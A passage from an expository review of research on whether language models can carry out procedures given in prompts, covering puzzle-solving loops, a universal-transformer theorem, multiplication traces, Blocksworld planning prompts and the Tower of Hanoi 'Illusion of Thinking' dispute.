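Because this pass made changes, the procedure checks all the clues again. It makes no changes on the second pass, so it stops and translates the numbers back into objects.

The prompt supplied the representation, the repair rule and the test for stopping. The model had to read clues about books, birds or golfers, turn them into statements about numbers, and run the loop on five objects instead of three. Translating the clues requires understanding English, and the prompt shows how to do it by example but gives no rules for it. A rival system had reached 77% by combining GPT-3 with an external reasoning program, and the model here did about as well without one.

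Jojic and colleagues acknowledge that the loop has a bug and may never end. Suppose it starts from the same assignment, x = 2, y = 3, z = 1, and the clues are that x is the second biggest and that x is bigger than y. The first clue holds but the second does not, so x and y swap values, giving x = 3 and y = 2. On the next pass the first clue fails, and the repair swaps them back. The only solution is x = 2, y = 1, z = 3, but the procedure never changes z, so the swaps repeat forever. When the model got stuck in such a loop, Jojic and colleagues used its answer after the fourth pass.

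A model that followed the procedure perfectly would therefore still have scored below 100%. Some of the missing 24 points probably come from errors in the procedure rather than in the model's execution, and the score alone doesn't separate the two.

### Comparing models that get different prompts

These results make Jojic and colleagues sceptical of comparisons between models. If one model solves a task and another does not, perhaps nobody has yet found the right prompt for the second. They would not be surprised if better prompts eventually enabled code-davinci-002 to solve all their tasks perfectly. They suggest that some hard BIG-bench tasks may be better for "evaluating the skills of prompt engineers rather than the LLMs themselves".

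The longest common subsequence of two strings is the longest series of letters that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. On strings of up to six letters, code-davinci-002 found the length of this subsequence 93% of the time with a detailed trace and a harness that deleted old states. GPT-4, a much stronger model, scored 49% when simply asked to write out the standard algorithm and run it, and 69% when also asked for intermediate steps.

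A year later, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 precise written instructions for the same problems, and it scored 100%. They did the same for 26 textbook algorithms, with ten small random inputs for each. GPT-4 got every one right, while text-davinci-003 averaged 36.2% and GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 35.0%. When the prompt gave the algorithm as Python code instead, GPT-4's average fell to 65.4%.

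The choice of prompt can change which model scores higher. On bubble sort with written instructions, text-davinci-003 scored 70% and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 60%, a difference of one problem out of ten. With Python code, text-davinci-003 scored 0% and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 100%.

The sceptical conclusion is right about comparisons in which models get different amounts of help, and about claims that a model cannot do a task at all. It is less convincing when every model gets the same procedure. GPT-4's lead over the two older models across 26 algorithms is too large and consistent to be explained by a lucky choice of wording, and suggests that GPT-4 was better at following instructions. But all three models scored 0% on four further algorithms that need heavy calculation with decimals, where GPT-4 followed the steps but got the arithmetic wrong.

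### One transformer for every computable task

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved a theorem that takes the sceptical argument to its extreme. A function is *computable* if some Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can work out its value for every input. The theorem is that there is a single transformer of fixed size that can compute every computable function, given a suitable prompt. For each function *f* there is a prompt *p* such that, for every input *x*,

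readout(generate(*p* + tokenize(*x*))) = *f*(*x*).

Here "tokenize" converts the input into the transformer's vocabulary, "generate" is the text the transformer writes, and "readout" extracts the answer from that text. The transformer is fixed first and stays the same for every function. The prompt can then depend on the function but not on the input, which can be of any length.

In the proof, Qiu and colleagues write the prompt as a program, using a small language they devised for a machine with two endless tapes of 0s and 1s. Its instructions move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell contains a particular digit, or halt. The running-record method for parity, for instance, would become a loop that reads a digit from one tape, flips a bit on the other if the digit is 1, and moves on. The construction needs a vocabulary of only 23 tokens.

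The transformer runs the program by writing down each instruction as it carries it out. It has no separate memory for the tapes, so to read a cell it looks back through its own text for the last value it wrote there. If a Turing machine needs *t* steps for a task, the transformer needs at most on the order of *t* log *t* steps, so the method is reasonably efficient in theory.

Qiu and colleagues also rule out some trivial explanations. The transformer is finite, so it cannot have memorised infinitely many functions. A finite prompt cannot list the answers to infinitely many inputs. The tokenize and readout steps are too fast to do the computation themselves.

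A model's success at a task under some prompt isn't, by itself, evidence that the model is competent at that task. With the right prompt, this transformer can do every computable task, but all it has built in is how to run programs. Everything specific to addition, sorting or any other task is in the prompt. In the same way, an ordinary computer isn't good at chess merely because someone could write a chess program for it.

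This result applies only in part to real language models. Qiu and colleagues built their transformer for the proof and did not train it on text. The main theorem assumes exact arithmetic and a form of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier text) that uses only the best match, whereas real models spread their attention over many tokens. Real models also have limited room for text, and they make mistakes. The theorem does not imply that GPT-4 can follow every program, so finding that it reliably follows a particular one is informative.

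Real prompts also leave some steps to the model. In the addition prompt, the model had to add single digits itself. In the puzzle prompt, it had to understand clues about golfers, and the bubble-sort fragments did not include a complete run. The more a prompt leaves out, the more the model's success shows about the model, so the sceptical argument is strongest for prompts that are almost programs.

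### Multiplication traces that stopped working

A correct procedure in the prompt does not guarantee success. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested multiplication of numbers with up to five digits each. Without examples, GPT-4 got 59% right when both numbers had three digits, and ChatGPT got 55%. The researchers then gave GPT-4 solved examples with scratchpads. To multiply 35 by 90, the scratchpad multiplies 35 by 0 and then by 9, one digit at a time and with each carry explained, then adds the two partial products. Accuracy rose for most problem sizes but still fell to zero as the numbers got longer.

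They concluded that writing out steps cannot overcome a fundamental weakness of transformers, which is that the models produce one word after another without a global understanding of the task. They argued mathematically that if a procedure has *n* independent steps, each of which goes wrong with probability ε, and errors rarely cancel, the chance of a correct answer is about (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows.

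The formula is sound under its assumptions, but whether a model can follow a long procedure depends on its error rate per step. Multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25 single-digit products. With an error rate of 10% per product, all 25 would be right only 7% of the time. With 1% the figure is 78%, and with 0.1% it is 98%. Later researchers have measured models' error rates in tests of execution alone.

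The scratchpad Dziri and colleagues used also skipped steps that Zhou and colleagues might have written out. It showed the single-digit products but added the partial products in one step, so multiplying two five-digit numbers meant adding five long numbers without any working. Dziri and colleagues tried several versions, some more detailed, and this one worked best, so adding detail did not necessarily help. Their sampling settings may also have hurt performance. Zhou and colleagues had the model choose the most likely token every time, while Dziri and colleagues had it choose at random among the likelier ones, which gives it more chances to make a mistake in a long trace.

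The two teams' multiplication results don't directly contradict each other. Zhou and colleagues reached 79.7% with an older model, but on easier problems, with answers of at most seven digits and one number always below 1,000. Neither result shows how well GPT-4 would multiply two five-digit numbers with every addition written out.

Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on scratchpads for multiplying numbers of up to three digits by two digits. It became almost perfect at those sizes but failed on larger ones. Of the four-by-two-digit products it got right, 82.3% had at least one error in the working. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that right answers in addition always came with correct steps. A model can write out a procedure and still get its answer in some other way, so evaluators have to check the steps as well as the answer.

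### The same tasks without a supplied procedure

Newer models can do much of this without help, in effect writing the traces that researchers had to write for them in 2022. GPT-5 could handle long parity problems once it had room to reason. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), almost all the tested models sorted numbers perfectly. The same models did well at addition, but they could multiply accurately only if they reasoned at length, using between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. By comparison, code-davinci-002 had an input limit of 8,000 tokens.

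Without written reasoning, multiplication is still hard. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models get more than 90% of three-digit problems right when they have to answer immediately, but even the leading models cannot solve five-digit problems. *Faith and Fate* had found that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit problems right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that leading models stayed above 50% accuracy for numbers of up to eight digits, while every model failed at 15 digits.

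Long sums still cause errors too. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits. Most made some mistakes at 20 digits, and accuracy fell further as the numbers got longer. These models have certainly seen the school method many times in training, so their errors presumably come from carrying it out rather than from finding it. The one exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code and so leave the execution to a program.

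## Blocksworld: instructions that work only for a narrow class of problems

The methods for addition and bubble sort determine every step. A planning problem usually allows several legal moves at each step, and the solver has to find a sequence that reaches the goal. Blocksworld, a classic planning problem, has a simple method that always works, so it is a good test of whether a model can take a general procedure from a prompt and apply it widely. In 2024, researchers concluded that the models of the time could not. Newer models solve much larger Blocksworld problems without being given a method.

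### The blocks and a method that always works

A Blocksworld problem starts with labelled blocks, some on a table and some in stacks, and the solver must move them into a specified different arrangement. The solver can hold one block at a time and has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, unstack a block from another, and stack a block on another. It can move a block, or stack another block on it, only if nothing is already on top of it.

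Suppose that C is on A, B is by itself, and the goal is a stack with C at the bottom, A in the middle and B on top. One method that solves every such problem is to put all the blocks on the table and then build the goal from the bottom up:

1. Unstack C from A and put it down.
2. Pick up A and stack it on C.
3. Pick up B and stack it on A.

The method can waste moves by taking apart a stack that was already correct. A version that leaves correctly placed blocks alone never needs more than twice as many moves as the shortest plan, because every other block has to move at least once and this version moves it at most twice.

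*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks and used a program to check each plan. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34.3%. When the example also gave the state before and after each action and explained why the action was legal, it solved 35.6%. With one plain example, it solved 4.3% on Mystery Blocksworld, which uses the same problems but renames the actions and objects.

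### Five prompts, from general to narrow

The annotated example showed how to check a plan but not how to find one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, therefore wrote a series of prompts with increasingly specific advice:

- **Step by step:** the sentence "let's think step by step", which could go with any problem.
- **Progression proof:** solved examples with the state and a justification at each action, as in the 2023 study. This format suits any problem written in PDDL, a standard formal language for planning.
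- **Universal algorithm:** worked examples of taking everything apart and rebuilding, which suits every Blocksworld problem.
- **Stacking:** worked examples of the rebuilding half only. It suits "table-to-stack" problems, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack.
- **Alphabetical stacking:** the same, but only for stacks in alphabetical order.

A table-to-stack problem requires very little planning. The solver finds the block that belongs at the bottom and then adds the others in the order given by the goal. If the order is always alphabetical, the solver only has to add the block with the next letter each time.

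The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. They first tried each prompt on the whole class of problems it was meant for. Only the prompts for the narrowest classes helped much, and even those stopped helping when problems had more than a handful of blocks. A conventional planning program solved every problem.

The researchers then gave the models 261 table-to-stack problems, with goal stacks of 3 to 20 blocks. The worked examples in the stacking prompt had two and three blocks. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, including results for prompts with solved examples but no reasoning.

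| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| Step by step | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Solved examples from all of Blocksworld | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| Progression proof | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Universal algorithm | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Solved table-to-stack examples | 8.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| Stacking | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

The universal algorithm raised GPT-4 to 51.3%, and it did better than the stacking prompt with Claude 3 Opus. These results, from Stechly and colleagues' own paper, don't support their claim that only the most specific prompt came anywhere near GPT-4's improvement from 3.8% to 59.3%. The large gap is between prompts that contain a method for building a stack and prompts that do not. Solved examples of exactly the right kind, without the method, left GPT-4 at 8.8%.

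The universal algorithm therefore helped on the easiest problems it covers, but not much across Blocksworld as a whole. Taking stacks apart adds steps, and the solver has to keep track of which blocks are free as they move.

### Whether the models learned a procedure

Accuracy fell drastically with every prompt as the goal stacks grew. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models matched patterns in the examples rather than learning a general algorithm. But GPT-4 extended the stacking method to some extent. It solved about 155 problems (59.3%), and three blocks can form only six different stacks, so most of the stacks it built were presumably taller than any in the examples.

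To find out why accuracy falls with length, the researchers asked GPT-4-Turbo to simplify nested arithmetic expressions such as 3 / (9 − (5 + (1))), with up to 29 operations and only single-digit intermediate results. With worked examples, it got 50.4% right, yet it made no mistakes on the 118 single operations that can occur in such expressions. Because the model could carry out each step, the researchers inferred that it had failed to learn the algorithm.

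That inference is weak because each step also involves finding the innermost brackets and copying the rest of the expression, and the 118 problems tested neither. Copying was the main source of errors in the addition experiments of Zhou, Nova and colleagues.

The coin-flip task raises a different difficulty, because GPT-4-Turbo evidently knew how to solve it already and took little from the worked examples. Its accuracy with them, which stayed above 90% for up to 30 people, is therefore weak evidence that it learned from the prompt. It averaged 98.9% with correct examples, 96.8% with incorrect ones, and 95.7% with "let's think step by step".

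### What specific advice costs

Stechly and colleagues describe a sharp trade-off between better performance and the human work needed to get it. The most general prompts take almost no human work, because one sentence suits every problem and a program can write progression proofs without any Blocksworld-specific knowledge. For the universal algorithm, a person has to know a method that works and write out examples of it. For the stacking prompt, a person also has to recognise that table-to-stack problems form a simpler class.

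The stacking prompt is shorter than the universal one, but covering Blocksworld this way would take more work because problems that start with stacks on the table require other prompts. The researchers consider it infeasible to write one for every class of problem. A person would also have to decide which prompt suits each new problem.

A prompt can also help on fewer problems than its author expects. Stechly and colleagues distinguish the problems that a procedure would solve if the model followed it from the problems on which the prompt improves results. The universal algorithm would solve every Blocksworld problem, but the prompt improved results on a much smaller set. An evaluator who tested only small table-to-stack problems could easily conclude that the prompt helps on all of Blocksworld.

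### The "Clever Hans" objection

Valmeekam and colleagues warned that when a person reads a model's plan, points out flaws and asks again until the plan works, the person may be doing the actual planning. They saw a similarity to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. It tapped out answers with a hoof, but it was responding to slight, unintended movements by its questioners.

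They therefore tested models both alone and with outside programs that checked or repaired the plans. A checking program can report that an action is illegal because a block has another on top of it. Unlike a person, it does not unintentionally hint at a better plan.

Someone who writes a procedure into a prompt before seeing the test problem cannot react to the model's mistakes or steer it towards a particular answer, as someone correcting its plan can. But the writer has still done some of the planning in advance, for a whole class of problems. The narrower the class, the closer the prompt comes to giving the answer. With alphabetical stacks, the writer knows the entire plan except for the number of blocks.

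### Showing a search instead of a solution

Other researchers thought the problem was that worked examples go straight to the goal, leaving out the attempts and dead ends that are part of solving an unfamiliar problem. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues, 2023) therefore included the search itself in the prompt.

One of their tasks was the game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. For 8, 6, 4 and 4, their example starts with 8 − 6 = 2, which leaves 4, 4 and 2. Adding the two 4s leaves 8 and 2, which cannot make 24, so the search backtracks and adds 4 and 2 instead. This leaves 6 and 4, which multiply to 24. The researchers wrote down their own searches, chose some at random and put them into a uniform format.

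The model then searches within a single answer, without a program to direct it. This method scored 71% on the game of 24. Tree of Thoughts, in which a program runs the search and calls the model repeatedly, scored 69%. Prompting with ordinary chain-of-thought examples and taking a vote over ten answers scored 9%.

On Blocksworld the method helped less, because models lost track of where the blocks were. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) introduced a version called AoT+, in which the examples regularly restate the position of every block. The examples may also include randomly chosen wrong turns in place of a person's search, as long as they end with the steps that reach the goal. The table gives the percentage of Blocksworld problems solved. In LLM-Modulo, an outside program checks each plan and sends the errors back to the model.

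| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 35 | 34 | 43 | 25 |
| Algorithm of Thoughts | 45 | 43 | 66 | 35 |
| AoT+ | 82 | 73 | 82 | 77 |
| LLM-Modulo | 82 | 48 | 19 | 34 |

With GPT-4, AoT+ matched the system with an outside checker while using about a third as many tokens, and it exceeded the human score of 78%. Nearly all the improvement over the earlier method came from restating the arrangement of the blocks, which alone raised GPT-4 from 45% to 84%. Random wrong turns alone left it at 44%.

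These prompts supplied much more than the idea of searching. The Blocksworld prompt that Sel and colleagues print has six solved problems with four blocks each. Five of the solutions put every block on the table and then build the goal, which is the universal method again. The solver hits only two brief dead ends, each time trying one illegal move and correcting it. The examples also give reasons for their moves, so the moves do not look random. The model had to apply the method to new arrangements but did not have to discover it.

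AoT+ therefore looks like the universal algorithm with better record-keeping. Both offered a method, but AoT+ restated the arrangement of the blocks more often. The progression proof restated it at every action but offered no method. AoT+ worked on Blocksworld problems in general, which is evidence against the view that only narrow advice can help. It is not evidence that the models could handle much larger problems, because Sel and colleagues say they closely followed the set-up of the 2023 study, where the problems had at most five blocks.

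### Reasoning models without a supplied method

In late 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) gave it the 600 small problems with no examples, and it solved 97.8%. The best of the ordinary models they tested, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. But o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps.

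Later models did much better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, made 45 new problems with between 5 and 477 blocks. The prompt contained the rules of Blocksworld, solved examples from two other planning tasks and a short checklist about format and legal moves, but no method for solving Blocksworld. The models had one attempt at each problem and no tools. Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 of the 45 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34 and GPT-5 21. GPT-4.1, an ordinary model from earlier in 2025, solved three. The best conventional planner solved 29 within its limit of 30 minutes per problem.

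Gemini's written reasoning often adopted the universal method of putting all the blocks on the table and building the goal from scratch. The model now came up with the kind of procedure that the 2024 prompts had supplied.

A model can also choose a method that moves fewer blocks. In one problem from *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro was given a scrambled list of facts about 50 blocks and had to put block 3 on block 16. According to a summary of its reasoning, it found seven blocks above block 3 and three above block 16, and planned to move only those ten out of the way. The prompt included one solved four-block problem but didn't explain a method.

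On problems that required collecting 4 to 220 blocks into a single stack, the model found some shortest plans for more than 100 blocks. Bohnet and colleagues report that it solved about 58% of these problems and only 21% optimally, although they also say that its plans were optimal whenever it succeeded. Its successful plans took about 47 tokens of reasoning per step, whatever their length, which suggests that it worked through a procedure one step at a time.

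Some recent models still benefit from outside help. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports results on four sets of planning problems, including Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with the paper's system of agents, which brought it to 100% on three of the four sets. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on its own and gained almost nothing from the system.

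These results overturn the practical side of the 2024 conclusion, because nobody needs to write a separate prompt for each kind of Blocksworld problem when a model can solve large, varied problems from the rules. They do not show whether models can learn an unfamiliar procedure from a prompt, because the prompts did not contain one. As with parity, the training data probably included both the problem and its standard method. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still consistently recognised the task as Blocksworld. Its success on the renamed problems is good evidence that it can select and execute a method, but weak evidence that it can discover one.

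Recall cannot explain all of the results, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro never identified four of the other planning tasks when they were disguised, yet it solved nearly as many of those problems as in their original form. Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote their problems as changes to an abstract network, with no mention of blocks or stacks. Gemini 3 Pro still found shortest plans, but it began to fail on smaller problems than before, at around 90 goal blocks.

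A person can also supply the procedure through training. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) trained a small transformer on individual steps of the universal method, using 500 problems of each size from 5 to 40 blocks. A harness then ran the model in a loop, giving it only the current instruction and the information needed to carry it out. The model solved all 1,800 new problems that began with a single stack, and all but two of another 1,800 that could begin with several. The test problems were the same sizes as the training problems, so the experiment did not test length generalisation. When trained on only five problems per size, the model solved none of the 40-block problems that began with a single stack. The model learned a plan-making method that Futuhi and Sturtevant had chosen and divided into steps, though they describe the model as learning to plan.

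## Tower of Hanoi: supplying the algorithm without any gain

In Blocksworld, a supplied method at least helped with small stacks, but in 2025 researchers at Apple reported that supplying an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made almost no difference. The algorithm is short and well known, but the list of moves it produces is very long. The result started a public dispute about what the models had failed at.

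### The puzzle and its solution

The puzzle has three pegs and *n* disks of different sizes. All the disks start on the first peg, stacked in order of size with the largest at the bottom, and the player must move them to the third peg. The player can move only the top disk on a peg, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one.

The standard solution is *recursive*, meaning that it solves the puzzle by solving smaller copies of it:

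1. Move the top *n* − 1 disks to the second peg, using this same method.
2. Move the largest disk to the third peg.
3. Move the other *n* − 1 disks onto it, again using this method.

With a single disk, only step 2 remains. With three disks, numbered from smallest to largest, the moves are disk 1 to peg 3, disk 2 to peg 2, disk 1 to peg 2, disk 3 to peg 3, disk 1 to peg 1, disk 2 to peg 3 and disk 1 to peg 3.

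The method moves the *n* − 1 smaller disks twice and the largest disk once, so the number of moves for *n* disks is *M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1. Starting from *M*(1) = 1, this gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general 2ⁿ − 1. No solution is shorter, because the largest disk can move only when all the others are together on one peg. Ten disks therefore need 1,023 moves, although the instructions are no longer than for three.

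### How errors compound

The formula that Dziri and colleagues applied to multiplication also works here. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, it solves an *n*-disk puzzle with probability *p* raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1, again assuming that errors are independent and never corrected. With 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of a perfect ten-disk solution is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. The table gives the chance of success, in per cent, for three levels of accuracy per move.

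| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73 | 97 | 99.7 |
| 7 | 127 | 28 | 88 | 99 |
| 8 | 255 | 8 | 77 | 97 |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01 | 36 | 90 |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01 | 2 | 66 |

If the error rate per move is constant, each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success, because it doubles the number of moves. A model that succeeds 81% of the time at one size would succeed 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% of the time at the next four. A constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse when success is plotted against the number of disks.

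### The experiment with a supplied algorithm

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four puzzles of adjustable size. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers analysed 25 answers per model for each puzzle size and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move, and one illegal move meant failure. The solution did not have to be the shortest.

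Claude with reasoning solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks and soon solved almost nothing. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 18.2% at eight disks, and its accuracy collapsed at nine.

The researchers then added an algorithm to the prompt. Accuracy did not improve, and it collapsed at about the same number of disks as before. They got the same result with Checker Jumping, in which *n* red checkers and *n* blue ones, in a row with a gap between the colours, have to change places. A checker can slide forward into the gap or jump forward over one checker of the other colour, and the shortest solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.

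The appendix prints both additions to the prompt. The one for the Tower of Hanoi is the recursive method in pseudocode, a mixture of English and programming notation. The procedure takes a number of disks, a starting peg, a target peg and a spare peg. If there is one disk, it adds that disk's move to a list. Otherwise it calls itself for the smaller stack, adds the largest disk's move, and calls itself for the smaller stack again. In a note, the model is told to track which disk is on top of each peg and that it "can use this algorithm as a scratchpad".

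This algorithm is correct and complete, but the prompt has no worked trace and does not show how to record disk positions or unfinished calls. The required answer is a list of moves without positions. In the addition, bubble-sort and Blocksworld experiments, much of the gain came from writing out the state at every step. Both Hanoi conditions also included a solved three-disk example, so even the prompt without the algorithm gave some guidance.

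The Checker Jumping prompt supplies a different kind of procedure, a search that goes through the row from left to right, tries every legal move, and backs up when it gets stuck. It contains no rule for telling good moves from bad ones. With two checkers of each colour, a faithful run would slide a red checker into the gap, slide the other red checker up behind it, and then have to back up because no legal move remains.

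### What equal scores show

Shojaee and colleagues found the result surprising because finding a solution should take much more computation than carrying out a given one. They concluded that reasoning models are limited in following logical steps as well as in finding a strategy.

Supplying an algorithm should help only if the model may lack one. Suppose a model has a working method with probability *d* and, when it has one, carries it out perfectly with probability *e*. Its unaided score is *d* × *e*. Supplying the algorithm raises *d* to 1, so the assisted score is *e*. If the model already knows the method, *d* is already 1 and the two scores are equal, however hard the method is to discover.

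The models almost certainly knew the algorithm already. Shojaee and colleagues print part of Claude's reasoning on the two-disk puzzle when no algorithm was supplied. Claude called the puzzle a classic, gave the formula 2ⁿ − 1 and wrote out the three recursive steps. The researchers also explain that they did not let models write programs because standard solutions probably exist in the training data. That is a sensible reason, but it also means there was little to gain from putting a standard solution in the prompt.

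Equal scores therefore suggest that execution is the limit in both conditions, which agrees with the researchers' claim that the models could not execute the algorithm reliably. The unaided scores are then a poor measure of whether a model can find the solution. The comparison is informative only at sizes where models sometimes succeed, because when *e* is zero, both scores are zero whatever *d* is.

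Shojaee and colleagues ran the Checker Jumping experiment in reply to critics who said the models had already memorised the Hanoi algorithm. Checker Jumping seems to be less familiar, so if the critics were right, supplying an algorithm should have helped. But a model given only a procedure for searching through all legal moves still has to find the solution, so *d* may hardly have changed.

Occasional slips are unlikely to explain the models' failures at Checker Jumping. Their accuracy had collapsed by four checkers of each colour, which takes only 24 moves, while they often made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. They probably lacked a good method for Checker Jumping, and the prompt did not give them one.

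### Whether the answers were too long

Within days, Lawsen (2025) argued in a comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the collapse came mainly from the design of the tests. A Hanoi solution takes about ten tokens per move, so a 64,000-token answer can fit the solution for 12 disks but not 13. Models also sometimes stopped before finishing. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short.

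The token limit is real, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped sizes above 12 disks from their revised version. But it cannot explain failures at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen first put the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that models must write out the whole list at every step. After correcting this assumption, Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggested that models misjudge how much space they have for output.

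Some models may stop early, but that alone would leave a correct, unfinished list of moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came within the first 100 or so moves of a ten-disk solution, and at around move 40 of an eight-disk solution.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also blame the output limit. They estimate eight tokens per move, which would put a 13-disk solution over the limit. They write that this matches the reported failures, but the models had already collapsed on puzzles with several fewer disks. Even with the 10,000 to 20,000 tokens they add for reasoning, a 12-disk solution would still fit by their estimates.

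Two other teams tested the explanation directly. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro try to solve the puzzle in stages. Each prompt asked for a fixed number of moves, starting from the position where the previous answer ended. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

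In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) asked models for whole solutions to puzzles with up to eight disks, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. Accuracy collapsed even though no answer reached the limit. They then let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 make one move at a time, while a program blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. Accuracy collapsed at fewer disks than before, and the models kept returning to positions they had already visited.

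These results are good evidence that output length is not the main cause, although Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only one model and Su and colleagues did not repeat their runs. Neither team supplied the algorithm. Solving the puzzle in stages also leaves the total number of moves unchanged, so errors can compound across several answers as they do within one.

Lawsen's other main objection was to a different puzzle, River Crossing. With a boat for three, six or more pairs of travellers cannot cross, yet the original version of *The Illusion of Thinking* counted those cases as failures. Lawsen was right, and the revised version omits them. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could reliably solve River Crossing for 100 pairs with a boat for four. The scoring mistake does not affect the experiment with supplied algorithms, which used only the other two puzzles.

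### Whether small errors explain the collapse

Khan and colleagues make a better point when they object that Shojaee and colleagues did not compare their results with what errors compounding at a constant rate would produce. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell whether a model did worse on large puzzles than its accuracy on small ones would suggest.

If "almost every time" at five disks means at least 95%, a constant error rate per move would give Claude a success rate of roughly 66% or more at eight disks, since the solution grows from 31 moves to 255 and 0.95 raised to the power 255/31 is 0.66. The reported accuracy was near zero, so the error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle, and compounding errors explain only part of the drop in accuracy.

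The positions of the first errors support the same conclusion. With a constant error rate, the first mistake would come at about the same move whatever the number of disks. But Claude got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks and fewer than 50 with 12. Shojaee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model applied its strategy inconsistently. Another possible reason is that it kept poorer records on large puzzles. Lawsen reports that models facing many disks list the moves without writing out the positions in between. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the reasoning became shorter once puzzles passed a certain size.

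When DeepSeek-R1 chose the most likely token every time instead of sampling at random, it collapsed at eight disks rather than nine. This suggests that random sampling was not the main cause of the collapse. Errors could still have compounded, because the most likely token can also be wrong.

### Programs instead of lists of moves

Lawsen also asked models for a Lua program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen acknowledges that there were too few trials for firm statistics.

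The programs are further evidence that the models already knew the algorithm, which helps explain why supplying it made no difference. Because a computer runs the programs, they are not evidence that the models could carry out the algorithm themselves. Lawsen writes that evaluations need to "distinguish reasoning from typing", but solving the puzzle by hand involves more than typing, because the solver has to keep track of the disks and the unfinished parts of the recursion.

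Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, came closer to separating the two abilities. They tested two DeepSeek models and two Qwen models, with five attempts at each size. In one condition, the model wrote a Python program and a computer ran it. In another, the model wrote pseudocode and then worked through it without running any code. In a third, the model had a scratchpad that let it continue a long answer over up to five calls. The table gives the number of successes out of five for DeepSeek-R1.

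| Method | 5 disks | 7 disks | 9 disks | 11 disks | 13 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model runs its own pseudocode | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scratchpad | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Computer runs the model's program | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All four models scored five out of five at every size when a computer ran the program they wrote, and all four scored zero with nine or more disks in the other conditions. The models could evidently produce the algorithm, and success depended on whether the model or a computer executed it.

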